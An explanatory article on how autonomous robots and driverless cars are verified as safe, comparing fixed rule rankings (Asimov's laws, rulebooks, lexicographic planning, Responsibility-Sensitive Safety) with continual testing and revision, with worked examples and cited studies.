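# Verifying the safety of complex autonomous robots: fixed rules versus continual testing

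## What does it mean to verify that a robot is safe?

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, chooses what to do and then moves, without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless cars, inspection drones, warehouse vehicles and household humanoids. Verifying such a robot, in the everyday sense of the word, means establishing that it will not behave dangerously, preferably before anyone gets hurt. Engineers go about this in two broad ways. They can write down in advance what the robot must never do and which rule takes priority when two conflict, or they can test the robot repeatedly and change its software, and sometimes the principles behind the software, whenever they find a failure. Most real projects do some of both, and the dispute is over which to rely on more.

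Autonomy makes a robot's safety hard to verify. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots for hazardous workplaces, compares three vacuum cleaners. An automatic one follows the same path round the room every time, an adaptive one spends longer where the floor is dirtiest, and an autonomous one might not clean at all because someone in the house is asleep. The autonomous cleaner is more useful because it can make that choice, but its behaviour depends on a judgement about the household, and testers can't try it in every household.

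### Sensing, deciding, acting

In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine a humanoid robot working in a care home in 2036. It uses sensor data to detect hazards, predicts what might follow from several possible actions, picks the safest plan and moves, perhaps to hand a resident a cup of coffee. It then repeats these steps, because its movement has changed the scene.

A failure at any stage can hurt someone. Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home*, a product-liability lawyer's account of humanoids already on sale, lists failures that makers ought to warn buyers about, and they match the stages of the loop. The robot may not reliably tell a child from an adult, and so might offer the hot cup to a visiting toddler (sensing). It may misinterpret a command and set the cup down where the resident is about to put an elbow (deciding). Or it may sense and decide correctly,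 then topple or grip too hard (acting).

A fault early in the loop can also make a normally cautious decision dangerous. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped and lost track of the pedestrian. It then pulled over, which is normally the careful thing to do, and dragged the person underneath it.

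Household robots are at an earlier stage than cars. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, the humanoid maker Figure announced in September 2026 that its robots had completed 56% of household-task trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, against 9% for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour. That is a large gain in competence, but the completion rate doesn't measure safety, since a robot can leave a bed half made without doing any harm, or knock over a lamp while finishing the job.

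### Unreasonable risk

No machine that moves among people is free of risk, so engineers define safety as the absence of *unreasonable* risk. Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a lawyer, trace this definition through ISO 26262, an international standard for road vehicles. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and it is unreasonable when society's moral concepts make it unacceptable in a given context. Judging a robot safe therefore takes a moral judgement as well as something like a calculation, and engineers cannot make the moral judgement alone. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey of research and regulation, draws the same conclusion and recommends involving the public in setting the acceptable level of risk.

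Regulators have adopted this idea of safety. European Union law requires manufacturers to document that an automated driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks over its lifetime. A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that they apply the same test and also require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human. The comparison with humans suits cars because police and insurers have counted human crashes for decades. Hardly any comparable figures exist for tasks such as carrying coffee. Mondaq also points out that the United States has no coherent set of rules for humanoid robots in the home.

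The definition leaves room for argument about what to count. Koopman and Widen write that, in practice, the car industry reduces each hazard separately until its risk is tolerable, and that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require anyone to add up the risks. Many individually tolerable risks could together make a robot intolerably dangerous. UL 4600, a standard specific to autonomous vehicles, covers the risk of the whole system and counts damage to property, animals and the environment as well as injury to people. Even a broad list of losses can miss some. Robotaxis in San Francisco have stopped to avoid a crash and blocked emergency crews, which makes the car safer but increases the danger to people waiting for help, such as those in a house fire.

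### The working terms

A **specification** is a precise statement of what the robot must and must not do, for example that its gripper never presses on a hand with more than a set force. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) observes that almost every method of checking needs one. Many specifications pair an assumption with a guarantee, such as "if the force sensor works, the gripper stays under the limit". If the sensor fails, the guarantee no longer applies.

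**Verification**, in the engineers' narrower sense, means checking that a system meets its specification. Researchers did this for Care-O-bot, a robot assistant in a test house at the University of Hertfordshire. The robot's behaviours are groups of high-level rules. They used model checking, in which a program examines every state of a model of the system to see whether a property holds. Residents could add their own behaviours, so the researchers provided checks for those too.

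**Validation** means checking that a system that meets its specification is also safe and fit for its use. A system can meet its specification and still be unsafe. Koopman and Widen cite an American recall of a driving system whose makers had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. A check against that programming would have found nothing wrong. ISO 26262 rests on the assumption that a system that carries out its design perfectly is safe. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers cases where such a system is unsafe because its requirements have gaps or its sensors have limits.

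A **learned component** is a part of the robot, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than hand-written instructions. An example is the network that interprets sonar images for an underwater robot following a pipe. Farrell and colleagues describe the choice between explicit rules and learned components as a compromise, since rules are often easier to inspect and verify, but learned components handle larger problems better.

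A system's **operational design domain** is the set of conditions engineers designed it to work in, including places, speeds and weather. For example, they might design a coffee-carrying robot only for level, well-lit indoor floors. Human operators keep traditional machines within such limits, as a pilot does by avoiding a storm. A robot with no operator has to enforce the limits itself, and it needs a safe response when conditions change too fast for it to leave.

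A **safety case** is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The new UN rules take this approach and require the manufacturer to demonstrate the absence of unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, recommends that the evidence include hardware and software versions, operating limits, the remaining risk and a record of what was not tested.

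A mathematical proof can be part of the evidence that a robot is safe, but it is easy to overrate. *Safe-ROS* (2025) presents a design in which a formally verified safety component monitors an unverified controller and can intervene. The design was tried on a nuclear-inspection robot. The paper acknowledges that its guarantees apply mainly to the safety component's decision-making. Showing that the whole robot is safe would require further argument about safe states, recovery and fault tolerance.

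### Asimov's laws and "Runaround"

The best-known scheme for fixing a robot's priorities in advance is the Three Laws of Robotics, which first appeared together in Isaac Asimov's short story *Runaround* (1942). The First Law forbids a robot from injuring a human being or letting one come to harm by doing nothing. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third Law requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. As written, the laws form a fixed priority ordering, a ranking of rules set before deployment in which a higher rule always overrides a lower one.

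In the story, two engineers, Powell and Donovan, are at a mining station on the sunlit side of Mercury. The photocell banks that protect them from the heat are failing, and they need selenium for the repair. Donovan sends their robot, Speedy, to a selenium pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later it has not returned, and his map shows it circling the pool.

Powell works out the reason. Carbon monoxide is seeping out near the pool and would corrode the robot's iron body. Speedy is an expensive model, so the manufacturer had strengthened its Third Law. Donovan had given the order casually, so the Second Law had only a weak effect. The two laws balance at a certain distance from the pool, and Speedy circles there. The men try to drive it off by throwing jars of oxalic acid, which gives off more carbon monoxide in the heat, but Speedy retreats only until the gas clears. Powell finally walks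 so far into the sun that he can't get back alive by himself. This triggers the First Law, and Speedy carries him to the shade.

Asimov describes competing strengths here, which Powell calls "potentials". The order pulls Speedy towards the pool with a constant strength *p*, and the danger pushes him away with a strength *q*(*r*), which grows as his distance *r* from the pool shrinks. He settles where *q*(*r*) = *p*. The acid raises *q*, which only moves the balance point outwards. A robot with strictly ranked rules would put the order above self-preservation without weighing *p* against *q*, so it would walk straight to the pool however casual the order and however thick the gas. So far as a story can test anything, this one therefore tests weighted rules more than a ranking. Only the First Law works as though it had strict priority, and Powell has to risk his life before he is certain that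 it does.

A strict ranking would not necessarily have saved the men. Speedy might have corroded at the pool, leaving them with neither robot nor selenium. Donovan had also failed to tell Speedy that lives depended on the errand. If Speedy had known, the First Law would presumably have applied from the start. A robot can apply any ranking, strict or weighted, only to what it has been able to find out.

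### Laws for the people who deploy robots

Roboticists have mostly been impatient with Asimov's Three Laws. Singer (2009), in *Isaac Asimov’s Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, calls them a plot device and quotes Rodney Brooks of the robot maker iRobot, who said he could not build them into a machine. Singer's larger complaint is that the laws draw attention away from the ethics of the people who build and use robots. Engineers have since programmed narrower rankings of rules, called rulebooks, by giving each rule a measure of how badly the robot breaks it.

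Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, and David Woods of Ohio State University developed that complaint the same year in the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. They objected that the First Law requires a robot to recognise people and read their intentions infallibly, which no robot could do. It also makes the robot responsible for safety, but in law a robot is a product, and after an accident people look for whoever built it, set it up or failed to stop it. The Second Law requires a robot to understand language better than robots then could. Many expensive robots could not follow the Third Law because they had no means of protecting themselves, even though software that blocks an operator's dangerous moves had existed since the 1960s. The objection about responsibility still holds, but the one about language is weaker now that home humanoids take spoken instructions, though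 not always correctly.

Murphy and Woods offered three replacements:

1. People may not deploy a robot unless the humans and the robot, taken together as a working system, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to people as their roles warrant. It might ignore a hacker entirely, or ask for a superior's confirmation when an order exceeds the speaker's authority.
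3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, so long as it hands over control smoothly to others and keeps to the first two laws.

Only the first of these laws is addressed to humans, but in practice all of them bind designers and operators, because a robot does not decide its own roles or plan its own handovers. Some of the accompanying advice has since become regulation. Murphy and Woods wanted robots to carry recorders like an aircraft's black box, and the UN rules of 2026 require one in driverless vehicles. But their laws are little use to a robot that has half a second to choose between two bad options. A demand for "the highest standards" also has no content until someone writes the standards and finds a way to check them.

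### The case for testing and revising

The argument for testing starts from the fact that nobody can list in advance everything that will happen to a robot in a street or a kitchen, and a rule covers only what its writers thought of. ISO 21448 partly reflects this, since it relies on engineers discovering hazards by repeated experiment. But, as Koopman and Widen note, it is also based on the assumption that engineers can get close enough to a complete specification before release. Taking the testing view seriously means dropping that assumption and planning to keep finding faults for as long as the robot is in use.

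Many failures have nothing to do with priorities. Another robotaxi in Koopman and Widen's collection drove into the back of a long articulated bus it was following because its software tracked only the front half. Any sensible ranking already forbids hitting buses, so a better ranking would not have prevented the crash. Only running the whole loop, including the sensors, reveals a fault like that. Physical tests can also reveal problems that simulated ones miss. Farrell and colleagues report that when researchers physically tested a robotic gripper for catching space debris, requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation conflicted with the limits of the real hardware.

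Simulation is still very useful because it is cheap and hurts nobody. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* cites a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues in which a crude simulation could reproduce all but one of 33 bugs that had appeared in a robot's field test. That is encouraging, but the field test had already found those bugs, and the main worry is bugs that nobody has found yet.

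At its best, this approach also helps engineers find its mistakes. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes the cycle that the robotaxi company Waymo uses. Before deployment, its engineers treat the safety criteria as predictions, based on simulation and field operations. After deployment, they compare the predictions with what happened on the road and refine the system, a step that is not built into a ranking fixed at the factory.

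With continual testing, some faults will be discovered among people who never agreed to take part in a test. Finding the rarest harms may also require more driving than any company can do before release. Defenders of testing answer that this is unavoidable, and *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* finds growing awareness that developers must test on real roads even where full validation is not yet possible. The UN rules are a compromise. Manufacturers must first make their safety case with simulation, track tests and road trials, then keep monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in service.

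### Three separate questions

Much of the disagreement between the two approaches comes from confusing what the robot should do, whether it does it, and how anyone would know. The car that rolled through stop signs did what its makers intended, but their intention was wrong. The car that hit the bus had an acceptable goal but failed to achieve it. A care robot that has carried coffee for a month without a spill may be safe or just lucky, and a month is too short to tell. Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of the AI company DeepMind similarly divided AI safety in general into specification, robustness and assurance, according to *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*.

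A ranking of rules specifies what the robot should do, and it can be entirely correct even if the robot cannot detect a child. Testing provides evidence of whether the robot does what it should, but testers have to decide what that is before they can count any run as a failure.

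## How can a ranking of rules control a machine?

A ranking of rules can control a robot only if the robot's planner, the software that chooses one movement from many candidates, can use the ranking to choose. The planner therefore needs a score for how badly each candidate would break each rule, and a way to compare candidates that break different rules.

### Strict ranking and weighted penalties

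The most common method is to multiply each score by a weight, add up the results and choose the candidate with the lowest total. The alternative is a strict ranking, which engineers call lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order. The planner compares candidates on the top rule first and uses the next rule only to break a tie.

Suppose a care robot is carrying coffee and someone steps close to its path. If it keeps moving, it will brush their sleeve, but if it stops suddenly, it will spill some coffee and arrive late.

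| Plan | Contact with a person (weight 100) | Spilled coffee (weight 10) | Delay (weight 1) | Weighted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep moving | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Stop short | 0 | 1 | 5 | 15 |

With weighted penalties, the robot keeps moving because 10 is less than 15. With a strict ranking, it stops short because that plan involves no contact, and the planner never considers the coffee. Raising the contact weight to 1,000 would reverse the weighted choice here, but a lighter touch, scoring 0.01, would again have a penalty of only 10, and the robot would keep moving. Whatever the weight, some contact is light enough that its penalty is smaller than the penalty for a spill.

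A strict ranking has the opposite problem, since a trivial difference on a high rule can outweigh a huge difference on a lower one. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two candidates with violation scores of [3.005, 100] and [3.006, 2]. The first is chosen because its score on the top rule is 0.001 lower, although it breaks the lower rule fifty times as badly.

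Their remedy is to sort each score into bands before comparing. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h might fall in the same band, and exceeding it by 10 km/h in a higher one. They apply this to a car approaching a broken-down vehicle, where the rules are to avoid collisions, make progress and stay in lane, ranked in that order. A path that stays in lane but makes little progress falls in bands 0, 5 and 0 for the three rules. A path that overtakes and then returns to the lane falls in bands 0, 1 and 1, so it is preferred for its lower progress band.

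Banding also makes the computation easier. When scores can take any value, no single number can reproduce a strict ranking in general. With a few bands per rule, software can write each option's bands as the digits of one number, with the highest-ranked rule first. An ordinary optimiser can then look for the lowest number, so 011 is preferred to 050. Halder and colleagues do this in binary.

The drawback is that the planner can't distinguish between two candidates in the same band. In the overtaking example, the collision rule has only one band for violations, so a scrape counts the same as a serious crash. Somebody also has to decide where the bands begin and end, which takes some of the same judgement as choosing weights.

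### Rulebooks

Developers can't always rank their rules in a single order of importance. A developer may be sure that avoiding a crash matters more than signalling correctly, but have no settled view on whether protecting property matters more than protecting animals. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) introduced rulebooks, a formalism that lets developers leave such pairs of rules unranked. They worked at the driverless-car company nuTonomy and used rulebooks to specify how its cars should behave.

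In a rulebook, a rule is a function that assigns each possible outcome a score of zero or more, where zero means full compliance. An outcome includes the movements of the robot and everyone else in the scene. If a speed-limit rule scores 0 below 45 km/h and 1 above it, a car that has to break the limit gets the same score whether it exceeds it by a little or a lot. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, perhaps multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that braking improves the score even when the car can't avoid hitting someone. They don't forbid any outcome, because sometimes every available outcome is terrible and the car must still choose one.

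The other part of a rulebook is the ranking, which can be partial. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) lists the possible relations between two rules: one outranks the other, they have equal rank, or they are incomparable, meaning that nobody has ranked them against each other. The ranking of rules then produces a ranking of outcomes:

*Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less badly.*

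If every rule ranks above or below every other, this is the strict ranking already described. Weighted penalties correspond to giving every rule equal rank. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) still uses essentially this definition.

### Four ways past an obstacle

Censi and colleagues illustrate the definition with a car that finds an obstacle in its lane. The car has four possible paths. Path *a* continues straight into the obstacle, *b* squeezes past without leaving the lane, *c* crosses the lane boundary to leave more room, and *d* does the same by a longer route. For simplicity, three of the rules score only 0 or 1.

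| Path | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance from the obstacle | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *a* | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| *b* | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
| *c* | 0 | 1 | 0 | second longest |
| *d* | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

The blockage rule ranks highest and the length rule ranks lowest. The lane-keeping and clearance rules fall between them and are not ranked against each other.

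Every other path beats *a*. Path *b* is longer than *a*, for example, but it does better on blockage, which outranks length. Path *c* beats *d* because it is shorter and they are otherwise equal. But *b* and *c* are incomparable, because *b* is worse on clearance, *c* is worse on lane keeping, and the only rule that outranks either of these is blockage, on which the two paths tie. So the rulebook eliminates *a* and *d* and leaves the choice between *b* and *c* open.

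Adding one priority settles the order. If lane keeping outranks clearance, the order from best to worst is *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*, and the car squeezes past. If clearance outranks lane keeping, it is *c*, *d*, *b*, *a*, and the car crosses the line. Censi and colleagues ran both versions on the planner of a Renault Zoe research car facing a stationary vehicle, and the planned path changed in this way.

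They see the gap in the ranking as an advantage, since it leaves implementers free to choose where the specification gives no order. But the car still has to take one path or the other. In nuTonomy's process, developers kept resolving ambiguities until they had a complete order. Somebody therefore decides how close a car may pass to a stopped vehicle, and if the ranking is partial, that person may be a developer rather than a regulator.

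### Adding rules without undoing old ones

A rulebook grows over time. Censi and colleagues imagine a base rulebook that applies everywhere, with regional additions such as which side of the road to use. They define three operations for extending one:

- *Priority refinement* adds a ranking between two rules that had none, as in the obstacle example.
- *Rule aggregation* merges rules of equal rank into one, for example by adding their scores with positive weights.
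- *Rule augmentation* adds a new rule below all the existing ones.

They prove that none of these operations reverses the rulebook's existing preferences between outcomes. This would not hold without the restriction on new rules. If a developer inserted "do not scare farm animals", one of their rarer examples, above lane keeping, a car that used to stay in its lane beside a field of sheep might now leave it. In 2019 nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups.

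Aggregation also allows ranking and weighting to be combined. In another Zoe experiment, the car had to change lanes near an intersection with a stationary vehicle in the way. The planner added the penalty for a late lane change to a weighted penalty for sharp turning, and ranked the sum below avoiding a blockage. Changing the weight altered the path but could not put the combined penalty ahead of avoiding a blockage.

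Engineers can also learn some of the lower rules from data. Censi and colleagues suggest learning the minimum clearance from an obstacle, because local driving habits differ. They claim that, with the safety rules at the top, such learning can never compromise safety, even if someone has tampered with the data. This is true within the formalism, because a learned rule at the bottom only decides between outcomes that the higher rules leave tied or unranked.

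The claim is weaker for a real car. Suppose the car learns from bad data that five centimetres is enough clearance. It predicts no collision on a path that passes a parked van at that distance, so the path violates neither the top rule nor the learned one. If the van is actually ten centimetres closer than the car estimated, the car hits it. The argument therefore holds only if the top rules include a margin for error, and engineers can't leave that margin entirely to learning.

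### One number for a whole ranking

Engineers sometimes want a single number for how badly a robot broke a rulebook, for example to compare thousands of simulated drives. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that searches simulated traffic for failures of driving software, uses an error value, which is the sum of the weights of the rules that the robot broke. Each rule's weight is 2 to the power of the number of rules ranked below it.

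Their example has four rules, and each weighs 2 raised to the number of rules ranked below it. "No collision" is at the top with three below it, so it weighs 2³ = 8. The next rule has two below it and weighs 2² = 4. The bottom two, one of which is clearance on the right, have none below them and weigh 2⁰ = 1 each. A car's score is the total weight of the rules it breaks. A car that collides and also passes too close on the right scores 8 + 1 = 9, while a car that breaks every rule except the one against collisions scores only 4 + 1 + 1 = 6.

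Powers of two work because each is larger than the sum of all the smaller ones (8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1), so minor violations can't together outweigh the violation of a rule that ranks above all of them. Halder and colleagues list rules with yes-or-no answers among the special cases in which weights can reproduce a strict ranking. However, the error value ignores severity, so a clipped mirror and a full-speed crash both add 8. The error value also compares outcomes that the rulebook left incomparable. In the obstacle example, lane keeping and clearance each have one rule below them and weigh 2, so breaking either counts as equally bad, although the rulebook doesn't rank them as equal.

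Chang and colleagues collected 19 driving rules, which have more than 10³⁵ possible orders. To make the choice manageable, they sorted the rules into seven groups and ranked the groups. This default ranking agreed with people's preferences in about 81% of comparisons. Users can then move a whole group. For an ambulance on duty, for example, they might rank making progress above keeping to the correct side of the road.

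### From a ranking to steering and braking

A real car has infinitely many possible paths, so software cannot compare them one by one. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that first searches for steering and acceleration commands that satisfy every rule. If there are none, the software lets the car break the lowest-ranked group of rules, by as little as possible, and searches again. If that fails, it restores the lowest group and relaxes the next one up, then relaxes both, and so on towards the top. Three groups give eight combinations, and each extra group doubles the number. The software never relaxes the car's physical limits, such as its maximum braking.

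The same method can check a drive afterwards. Given a recorded path, the software looks for one that would have broken the ranked rules less badly, and if it finds one, the recorded path fails. A ranking can therefore be used for verification even when a different method controls the car. Xiao and colleagues warn that a path could fail because of an alternative that is only slightly better, and suggest a "provisional pass" that would trigger a closer look.

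Another approach solves the levels in turn. The planner first minimises violations of the top rules, then minimises violations at each lower level without increasing those above it. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, tested this in simulation with 25 rules at Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company. With an older planner, the simulated car's outline overlapped another vehicle's in seven of 16 scenarios. Solving level by level removed the overlap in six of them and greatly reduced it in the seventh, but introduced a small overlap elsewhere. As expected from a ranking that puts comfort last, violations of the comfort rules rose by a median of 596%.

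Solving the ranking level by level is slow. It took a median of 10.85 seconds per decision, compared with 1.14 seconds for a single weighted sum. Both were unoptimised prototypes, but a car needs to make at least ten decisions a second. Engineers therefore often use a weighted sum instead, with weights spaced far apart, such as 100:10:1, which they hope will imitate the ranking.

Hajieghrary and colleagues worked out when such weights give exactly the same answer as the ranking. Each weight has to be large enough compared with the planner's ordinary performance goal, but the weights don't have to be widely spaced. In nine of the 11 types of scenario the researchers could calibrate, suitable weights for the top levels were equal or within a factor of about two of each other. Suitable weights also don't stay suitable for long. In one recorded episode of following a slow vehicle, weights that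 were right at one moment were still right a tenth of a second later in only 9 of 82 cases. A developer who says that a car "follows" a ranking may mean only that its weights imitate one, so an assessor should ask which method the car uses.

### Robot arms and humanoids

Roboticists have used strict rankings to control arms and humanoids for years, though they rank tasks such as keeping balance or moving a hand instead of traffic rules. The method relies on redundancy, or having more joints than a task needs. A person can keep a hand flat on a table while moving the elbow, because the hand's position doesn't fully determine the arm's. In the same way, a robot can move its joints to perform a lower-ranked task without disturbing a higher-ranked one. Engineers call the set of movements that leave a task unaffected the task's null space.

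*Nullspace Structure in Model Predictive Control* (2019) derives the standard formula for two tasks:

u = J₁⁺t₁ + (J₂N₁)⁺(t₂ − J₂J₁⁺t₁)

Here u is the list of joint speeds, and t₁ and t₂ are the speeds that the higher and lower tasks require. The matrices J₁ and J₂ convert joint speeds into task speeds, and the ⁺ sign marks a pseudo-inverse, which converts back using the least joint movement. N₁ removes any movement that would affect the higher task. The formula satisfies the higher task first, then makes up as much of the remaining shortfall in the lower task as the null space allows.

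A robot with a wheeled base and an arm that extends straight forward might be given the higher-ranked task of moving its hand forward at 2 cm/s and the lower-ranked task of moving its base forward at 3 cm/s. The controller first meets the higher task with the least movement, 1 cm/s from the base and 1 cm/s from the arm. This leaves the base 2 cm/s short of its target. The hand's speed stays the same only if changes to the base and arm speeds are equal and opposite, so the controller adds 2 cm/s to the base and subtracts 2 cm/s from the arm. The base now moves forward at 3 cm/s and the arm retracts at 1 cm/s, so the hand still moves forward at 2 cm/s. A third task, such as keeping the arm still, would have no effect because the first two already determine both speeds.

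This formula can't handle limits such as "no more than this much force", so many robots use hierarchical quadratic programming, which solves a small optimisation problem for each level of the ranking in turn. *Constrained Motion Planning for a Robotic Endoscope Holder* (2024) applies this method to surgery. The instrument must pivot about the point where it enters the body, and following the surgeon's view comes second. If these goals were weighted instead of ranked, the robot could press a little on the incision to get a better picture. *Balancing experiments on a torque-controlled humanoid with hierarchical inverse dynamics* (2013) describes a similar conflict, in which a robot that has been pushed may be unable both to slow its body's fall and to put its raised foot where it had planned.

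A task's rank doesn't always reflect its importance for safety. *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming* (2026) describes a controller for robots that people touch. The controller first sets the robot's motion through space, then minimizes any excess over a limit on kinetic energy, and finally uses any remaining freedom to preserve the arm's normal posture and movement. Because the energy limit ranks below the motion, the robot may exceed the limit when the two conflict.

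The ranking can also change while the robot moves. *Recursive Hierarchical Projection for Whole-Body Control with Task Priority Transition* (2021) gives each task a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the robot's freedom it takes from the tasks below, and changes that number gradually. Humanoids still use strict rankings too. *Online iLQR-MPC with Whole-Body Control for Robust Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) ranks tasks for the position of the body, the path of the swinging foot and the posture of the arms, and confines each task to the null space of those above it.

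### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A rule can also be a formula that a car checks continuously. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye to express the legal duty to take reasonable care in mathematics. Their paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, starts from five common-sense rules: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't assume that others will give way, be careful where you can't see far, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

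For a car following another in the same lane, the rule against hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum gap:

minimum gap = v_r·p + a·p²/2 + (v_r + a·p)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. The symbols are:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars
- p, the rear car's response time
- a, the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
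- b_min, the least braking the rear car will then apply
- b_max, the hardest braking it expects from the front car

The formula describes a bad case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car speeds up until it responds and then brakes only moderately. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car travels before it stops.

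Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with p = 0.5 seconds, a = 3 m/s², b_max = 8 m/s² and b_min = 4 m/s². The gap is 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. Changing only the assumed b_min, to 6 m/s², reduces the third term to 38.5 and the gap by nearly half, to about 24 metres.

The smaller gap is safe only if the rear car can brake at 6 m/s². If the road is wet and it manages only 4 m/s², it hits the stopped car at about 12 m/s (45 km/h) in the case the formula describes. A more cautious assumption, that the front car might stop instantly (an infinite b_max), widens the gap to 68 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not then flow normally. They want regulators to set the values, with different ones for ice or rain. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an introduction for logicians, quotes another set from a study of real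 driving (p = 0.3, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8), which gives a gap of about 34 metres at the same speed.

RSS also specifies what the car must do when the gap becomes too small. Within the response time it must start braking at b_min or harder, and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the car in front. The two cars are closest either at the start or once both have stopped, so checking those two moments is enough. As Hasuo explains, this turns a question about the future into a condition that the car can check now. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a later, computer-checked version of the argument, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that cars obeying the following-distance rule don't collide in its model.

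RSS mostly doesn't need to rank its own demands. The car calculates a limit on its acceleration for each vehicle around it and obeys the strictest, which satisfies the rest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this depends on how they chose the rules. If a car also had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, it could be required to accelerate and brake at the same time.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The front car must not brake harder than b_max or reverse. The rear car must respond within p, accelerate no faster than a, and be able to brake at b_min. It must also have correct data on both cars' positions and speeds, which Hasuo treats as a separate, unsolved problem, especially when a neural network supplies the data. The proof also covers only one scenario. Junctions, lane changes and pedestrians need their own rules and proofs, and Hasuo expects a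 complete set to take an enormous effort.

Even a complete set of rules would not prevent every crash. A car surrounded by others on a motorway can't avoid a collision if they steer into it. Under RSS, the car won't cause a crash as long as the assumptions hold. Censi and colleagues express this idea in a rulebook by ranking collisions for which the car would be at fault above collisions that others cause.

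Researchers tested how ranking collisions affected the Zoe's planner by simulating the sudden appearance of two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one driving the wrong way in the car's lane and one in the opposite lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the planner steered the car into the opposite lane because that gave it more distance to slow down before impact. When avoiding at-fault collisions took priority, the planner kept the car in its lane, where it hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher expected speed.

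## Where do fixed rankings fail, and can they be repaired?

A robot can follow its ranking exactly and still do something nobody wanted. The ranking may leave two options tied, or decide between them on a difference too small to matter. People may want a different order in a particular situation. Or the robot may misread the situation and apply a sensible rule to the wrong facts.

### Two people in danger at once

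Asimov's First Law doesn't say whom a robot should save when it may have time to save only one person. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, tested this situation with small wheeled robots in a 220 by 180 cm arena with a virtual "hole" 60 cm square. One robot, called A for Asimov, had the hole's position. The others, which stood in for people, could not detect the hole and drove straight at it.

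Every half second, A's software simulated about 30 possible moves up to ten seconds ahead and estimated how dangerous each would be for A and the others. If the person would be equally safe whatever A did, A chose a move that was safe for itself. Otherwise it chose the move that left the person in the least danger. In the paper's illustration, a low-speed collision scores 4 for danger and a fall into the hole scores 10, so A should risk a collision to keep someone out of the hole. In practice, A saved the other robots by getting in their way, which made them swerve.

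When A was alone in the arena, it always got round the hole to its goal. When one other robot was present, A always intercepted it before it reached the hole. The researchers then put two other robots in the arena, both starting at the same distance from the hole, and ran the experiment 33 times. A saved one robot in 16 runs, both in three and neither in 14, according to a blog post by Winfield (2014) that is also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*.

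A had time to save at least one. In the failed runs, it started towards one robot, turned when it detected that the other was also in danger, and lost too much time to save either. The software kept no record of its last choice, so a slight change in any robot's position could reverse the decision half a second later. Every decision in these runs obeyed the rule, even though A saved neither robot. Some of the successes were luck. The robots never started in exactly the same place or at the same instant, so A sometimes detected one danger well before the other.

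An obvious repair is to pick one person and stick to the choice. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out any rule for choosing because they thought it should rest on ethics, not engineering. That is a fair reason not to program a preference for one person over another, but a weaker reason not to choose at random and then commit, which favours nobody and would probably have saved a robot in most of the 14 failed runs. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that Asimov had reached the same solution. In his later novel *The Robots of Dawn*, a robot that faces an exact tie chooses at random and doesn't reconsider.

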